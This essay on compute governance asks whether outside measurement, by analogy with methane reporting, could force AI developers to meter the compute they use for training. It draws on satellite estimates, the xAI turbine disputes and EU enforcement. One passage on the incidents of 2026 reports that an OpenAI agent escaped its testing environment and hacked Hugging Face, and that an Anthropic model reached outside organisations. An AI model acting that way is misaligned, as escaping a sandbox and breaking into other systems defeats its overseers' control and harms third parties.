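None of these systems is ready for regulators to use as a meter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an April survey of such mechanisms, lists on-chip FLOP metering, proof of training and the receipts among those that still need research and development. It found that most of the highly feasible mechanisms provide monitoring or administrative enforcement, while those most needed to verify a treaty are the least developed. A government that wanted metered reports now would have to start with job logs, cloud bills and electricity records, and pay auditors to compare them.

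## Whether outside contradiction could force metered compute reporting

Methane reporting also relied on estimates until outside measurements helped to change it. That history suggests how AI developers could come to meter their compute, in five steps:

1. Companies publish a figure they have calculated, as American gas producers did in their reports to EPA.
2. Outsiders measure something that contradicts it, as NOAA's researchers did over Colorado.
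3. Other teams get similar results by different methods and trace the gap to particular causes, such as open tank hatches.
4. Measurement becomes affordable. One aircraft can now survey hundreds of sites in a flight.
5. A legislature or a large buyer demands measurements, as the EU did in both roles.

No published work seems to have applied this sequence to AI compute, so no critic has tested the comparison. Even for methane, nobody can show that the studies alone would have been enough to change the reporting rules, because EPA had proposed changes before Congress ordered them and the EU argued mainly from uncertainty about emissions.

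### Few published figures

American researchers could contradict EPA because the agency published an annual estimate for every source. Leading AI developers mostly do not disclose their training compute. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, a commentary rather than a systematic survey, lists compute budgets among the information they now withhold.

The way outsiders get their numbers is better evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It searched for them partly by looking at scores on standard tests. For image and video models, which have no such tests, it looked at users' preferences and the developers' computing resources.

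An estimate based on test scores can't be used to check the compute a developer reports. If a developer trains a good model with a quarter of the usual compute, the estimate will be four times too high, and an honest report will look like an understatement.

The margins of error are also wide. In its database as of January 2025, Epoch AI labelled an estimate "Confident" if it was accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. With a "Likely" estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁴, well below the EU threshold, to 3 × 10²⁶, well above California's. A compute report could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 to 3, the size of the gaps disputed in American methane reporting, without contradicting even a "Confident" estimate.

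DeepSeek published its chip-hours, and within weeks people disputed the cost figure based on them. Outsiders are willing to challenge such numbers when they have them. Under the AI Act, though, developers report their training compute to the Commission and don't have to publish it.

A law could make developers publish their compute, but a similar duty has had a poor start. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. Of the five summaries they could review, many from open-source developers, four met the standard, so the task was manageable. Later that month, an official told Bertuzzi (2026) that larger providers had been hesitant to share information (*EU AI Office would like companies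 to be more active on compliance*). The Commission could not enforce the duty until August, when it began to send formal requests. The response to those requests will better show whether a duty to publish compute would work.

### What satellites and thermal cameras can see

Computing does leave a trace outside the building, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat and something has to remove it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it gets from the cooling equipment to an estimate of computing capacity:

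1. Researchers find a site through news, permits or satellite images, and recognise it by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation.
2. In sharp images, with pixels of 30 cm or less, they count the cooling units and their fans.
3. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gives the cooling capacity.
4. They divide this by an overhead factor to get the IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment.
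5. They infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, then calculate how many chips the power could supply and how fast those chips could run.

At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), and the water flow listed in a permit gave almost the same capacity.

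Where Epoch had other reference values, such as estimates from known chip numbers, its results were between 77% and 118% of them. Epoch had used the reference data to tune the model, so this match is weaker evidence of accuracy than a comparison with independent data would be. It estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

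Epoch AI covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. It put its coverage at 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a range of 30% to 78%. Many smaller sites are missing, and some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans. Even so, outsiders can estimate the capacity of a large site much more closely than the computing used for a particular model.

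Thermal cameras can show whether equipment is running. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 35 gas turbines without permits to power its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), a legal group that opposed them. The mayor said 15 were in use, according to a Guardian report relayed by the programmer Simon Willison. The Center then commissioned a flight over the site in April 2025, and Gas Outlook reports that thermal images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat.

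De Chant reported in *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* (2025) that the turbines could produce up to 421 MW together. If they were all the same size, 15 would supply about 180 MW and 33 about 400 MW, so anyone who relied on the official count would have underestimated the available turbine power by more than half. But a hot turbine may be running at part load, and the site later drew 150 MW from the grid as well, according to the Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*. The images therefore refuted a statement about turbines but did not establish how much power the chips used.

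This is the closest parallel so far to the Colorado measurements, and some metering did follow. In July the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reports that the company would have to track every start-up, shutdown and combustion. xAI had applied in January, so the April images can't have prompted the application, though they may have affected how officials treated it. The permit also didn't cover every turbine on the site, since the Center's thermal images from 1 July showed 24.

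Reporters later used the same method at xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* says a drone filmed unpermitted turbines running there in late January 2026, nearly two weeks after EPA restated that they needed a permit first. In July, Pallone (2026), a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, wrote to Musk about the health risk to people living nearby.

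All of this pressure concerned air pollution, not how much xAI computed. People in Memphis breathe the exhaust, which gave them a reason to object and gave the law centre a case to bring. An understated compute figure harms no identifiable neighbour, so fewer people have a reason to pay for measurements or complain to a regulator.

### From a site's power to one training run

Even a perfect estimate of a site's power would give only an upper limit on its total computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole Omaha site at 237 MW of IT power, enough for about 199,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak speed. Epoch takes an H100's peak speed as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for 8-bit arithmetic.

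Assume that Epoch's estimate is exactly right, that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and that they achieve 40% utilisation. In 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the site could perform

$$199{,}000 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times 7.776 \times 10^{6} \times 0.4 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{27} \text{ FLOP}$$

The size of any one training run depends on how much of the site it uses:

| Share of the site used for 90 days | Training compute |
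|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 50% | 6.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 8.2% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP (California's threshold) |
| 0.8% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU's threshold) |

If a developer claimed to have trained a model there with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in those 90 days, the power estimate would refute the claim, because the chips couldn't do that much even at full speed. But the estimate wouldn't reveal that a developer had declared 10²⁵ FLOP and really used ten times as much. Both figures leave over 90% of the site free for other work, and the difference between them is much smaller than the error in the estimate. A developer trying to avoid a rule would understate its compute in this way.

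All the methane that escapes from a gas site belongs in the operator's report, so a high reading contradicts a low report. A data centre, however, does a lot of computing unrelated to training a particular model, such as answering users' questions. To check the compute declared for a training run, an outsider would have to know how much the other work used.

Outsiders may not even know which developer is using a site. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but labels this "speculative", even though Google owns the site. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a given site are often secret. A developer can also spread one training run over several sites, so each site's share looks small.

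Adding up all of a developer's sites solves the problem of split runs but loosens the limit. OpenAI has disclosed the total power of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. On the assumptions above, these could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, a hundred times California's threshold, so nearly any figure that OpenAI might declare for one model would fall within the limit.

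The limit is tighter for a small developer. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, it could perform only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, which is below the EU threshold. But 1,000 chips draw little more than a megawatt, and Epoch expects to miss many sites below 100 MW. An inspector would therefore learn the most from power use at the sites that satellites are least likely to find.

### Tracing a gap to its cause

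Methane researchers convinced people partly by repeating each other's work, and analysts can do the same for data centre capacity. Epoch has six sources for the power of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and they range from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch judged 147 MW the most trustworthy figure.

Independent groups agree less well on which sites are largest. Data Center Richness's *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch lists Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach one gigawatt, while the consultancy SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. The reason for the disagreement is hard to find because SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and doesn't publish it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.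 More open methods would help, but only by improving estimates of capacity.

To explain a gap in one model's reported compute, researchers would need the company's internal job logs, the equivalent of Rutherford's tank and valve measurements. Methane teams could often measure from a public road or find some operators who would let them in. AI researchers can't apply an average from other companies' training runs to a developer that refuses access, because each large run is different.

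Employees could provide evidence that satellites can't. According to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), the European Commission has set up a confidential channel for tech workers to report illegal conduct. An engineer with the logs could show that a run labelled as an experiment was part of training the final model. This would contradict a declared compute figure more directly than any image of a cooling tower, but it depends on someone being willing to take the risk of reporting it.

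Outside researchers may also find fewer errors in compute reports than they did in methane reports. Even honest gas companies had large errors, so researchers found gaps almost everywhere they looked. An AI developer that reports half the true figure has probably either misunderstood what to include or lied. A proven lie would cause a bigger scandal than a wrong emission factor, but the case for changing the methane rules came from finding the same error at company after company, which researchers couldn't expect with compute.

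### The cost of metering, and trade secrets

Cost was the main argument against measuring methane, but it is a weak one against metering compute, because chips and cluster software already record what they do. AI chips are also easy to count, because a few suppliers sell most of them, whereas in 1996 nobody knew how many valves the American gas industry had. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 2 million H100s. A regulator with the suppliers' sales records could start from an almost complete list of the equipment and ask what each batch of chips was doing.

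Verifying the records is the expensive part. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies do this, since they could check a customer's reported compute use. Such a check is stronger evidence than the developer's own log because a separate company keeps the data. But Google and xAI own large data centres, so no outside provider could confirm the figure for training there. A cloud company that has invested in its customer also has less reason to contradict it.

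Developers can object that compute is a trade secret. Heim and Koessler (2024) answer in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that a verifier can check compute without seeing the model's architecture, its training data or other proprietary details. The total also reveals fairly little, because a model with twice the parameters and half the training tokens takes about the same compute. But competitors can use the total to estimate roughly how much a developer spent on the run, which is probably the stronger objection.

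Confidential reporting to a regulator would meet that objection, but it would also keep the figure from the outsiders who might contradict it. OGMP 2.0 accepted the same tradeoff when it kept its members' asset data private. Cryptography may offer a compromise. *Emission Impossible* (2025) proposes a way for companies, including data centre operators, to support their carbon claims with verified data while keeping the data private. A developer could perhaps use a similar method to prove that its logs add up to less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The paper treats missing claims as a separate risk from misleading ones, and missing data would be the harder problem for compute too, since a proof based on the logs wouldn't cover a job the developer left out.

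### Who could play the EU's part

The EU could impose methane rules on foreign producers because it buys so much of their gas. It also buys AI, but its power over AI companies comes mainly from deciding who may sell in its market. The Commission can fine a company, restrict its market access or order it to take corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

In some ways the EU is in a stronger position with AI than with gas. Gas is mixed on the way to Europe, and an importer has to trace it through a chain of traders to a producer it may never have dealt with. The AI Act places its duties directly on the company that trained the model. There are also few reports to check, which matters because the regulator is small. EPA expected about 3,000 companies' facilities to report under its methane rule, while Epoch has found a few dozen models above the EU's threshold. *EU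 AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes the unit that evaluates models, and AP reports that the AI Office is taking on another 38 people.

The EU's political position is no stronger. Most of the developers are American, and AP reports that recent EU fines on American tech companies have irritated President Trump. American pressure also helped delay the methane import rules. If the Commission threatened to ban a leading model over a disputed compute figure, European businesses that use the model would oppose the ban too.

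Private buyers seem unlikely to be the first to demand metered reporting. A company that pays for an AI model cares about its price, reliability and security, and a more accurate FLOP figure changes none of them. A government could require metered reporting in its own contracts, much as gas buyers can ask for certificates, but a developer would agree only if it valued the contract more than its secrecy.

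### What the incidents of 2026 led to

Metering could also arrive without outside contradiction, for example after an accident. Incidents in the summer of 2026 gave some evidence of how governments react. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and that a recent Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations.

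The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, on what they covered. The Commission asked developers how they protect their models and buildings, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of released models. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the same two sets of questions, and neither account mentions training compute.

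Some of the AI Office's questions may still concern compute. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which include the compute threshold. But checking that a model is above 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't require a meter. Nor did a disputed compute figure prompt the EU's inquiries. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked them to the agents' hacking and asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

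President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work.

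The auditor's task is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length, and the quoted passages mention cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by models, but not compute. An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls without asking for its job logs, much as Cheniere's auditor checked its reporting procedure without confirming how much methane it emitted.

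The accord could still be used to introduce metering. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common testing method and that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. They could add compute records to what auditors check, but this would be voluntary, and the incidents gave them no particular reason to do it. Both incidents involved models doing things they shouldn't, and a perfect count of the operations used to train them wouldn't have prevented either. An accident would be more likely to lead to metering if it involved an undeclared model or a training run that the company didn't know about.

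### Penalties, export rules and treaties

A compute threshold backed by penalties seems the most likely way to get metered reports, because the EU already has one. According to Mondaq, the Commission's fines also apply to inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. The Commission can ask for whatever it needs to check a provider's compliance, which probably includes the logs behind a compute figure. A developer that had declared 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from an assumed utilisation would have good reason to check its logs before answering such a request.

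Outside estimates could help the Commission decide which developers to ask for information. If a developer declares a model just below the threshold and Epoch's estimate is three times higher, the gap is a reasonable ground for a request, though it proves nothing about the model. Contradiction would then play a smaller part than it did with methane, because it would start an inquiry into one company instead of building a case against a whole method of reporting.

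The incentive is weak for models far above the thresholds, though this could change if legislators raise them. Epoch AI extrapolates that around 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. If legislators keep raising the thresholds to cover only the leading models, some of those models will be close to a threshold, and their developers and the regulator will both care about the exact figure.

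Chip export rules could lead to metering less directly. The United States restricts which chips companies may sell to China, and to enforce this it mainly needs to know where the chips are. It could require new chips to report their location, which wouldn't measure how much computation they perform. But once chips had secure hardware for reporting location, a government could ask for usage data as well, and the few suppliers could build usage reporting into every new chip. Methane regulators had no such option, since thousands of companies run equipment from many different manufacturers.

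An international agreement to limit training would create the greatest demand for meters, because each side would worry that the other was cheating. Inspectors would then use the compute accounting described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, comparing declared work with what all the chips could have done. Satellite estimates would be much more useful here than for testing one company's figure, since they could reveal a site that a country hadn't declared. Epoch AI has begun to study sites in China, and its *AI data centers* page says it published a report on Huawei's Horinger data centre in November 2026. Its coverage would have to grow a lot first, because its database still leaves out about half of the world's AI computing, and a country could run a forbidden training job at a site that nobody was watching.
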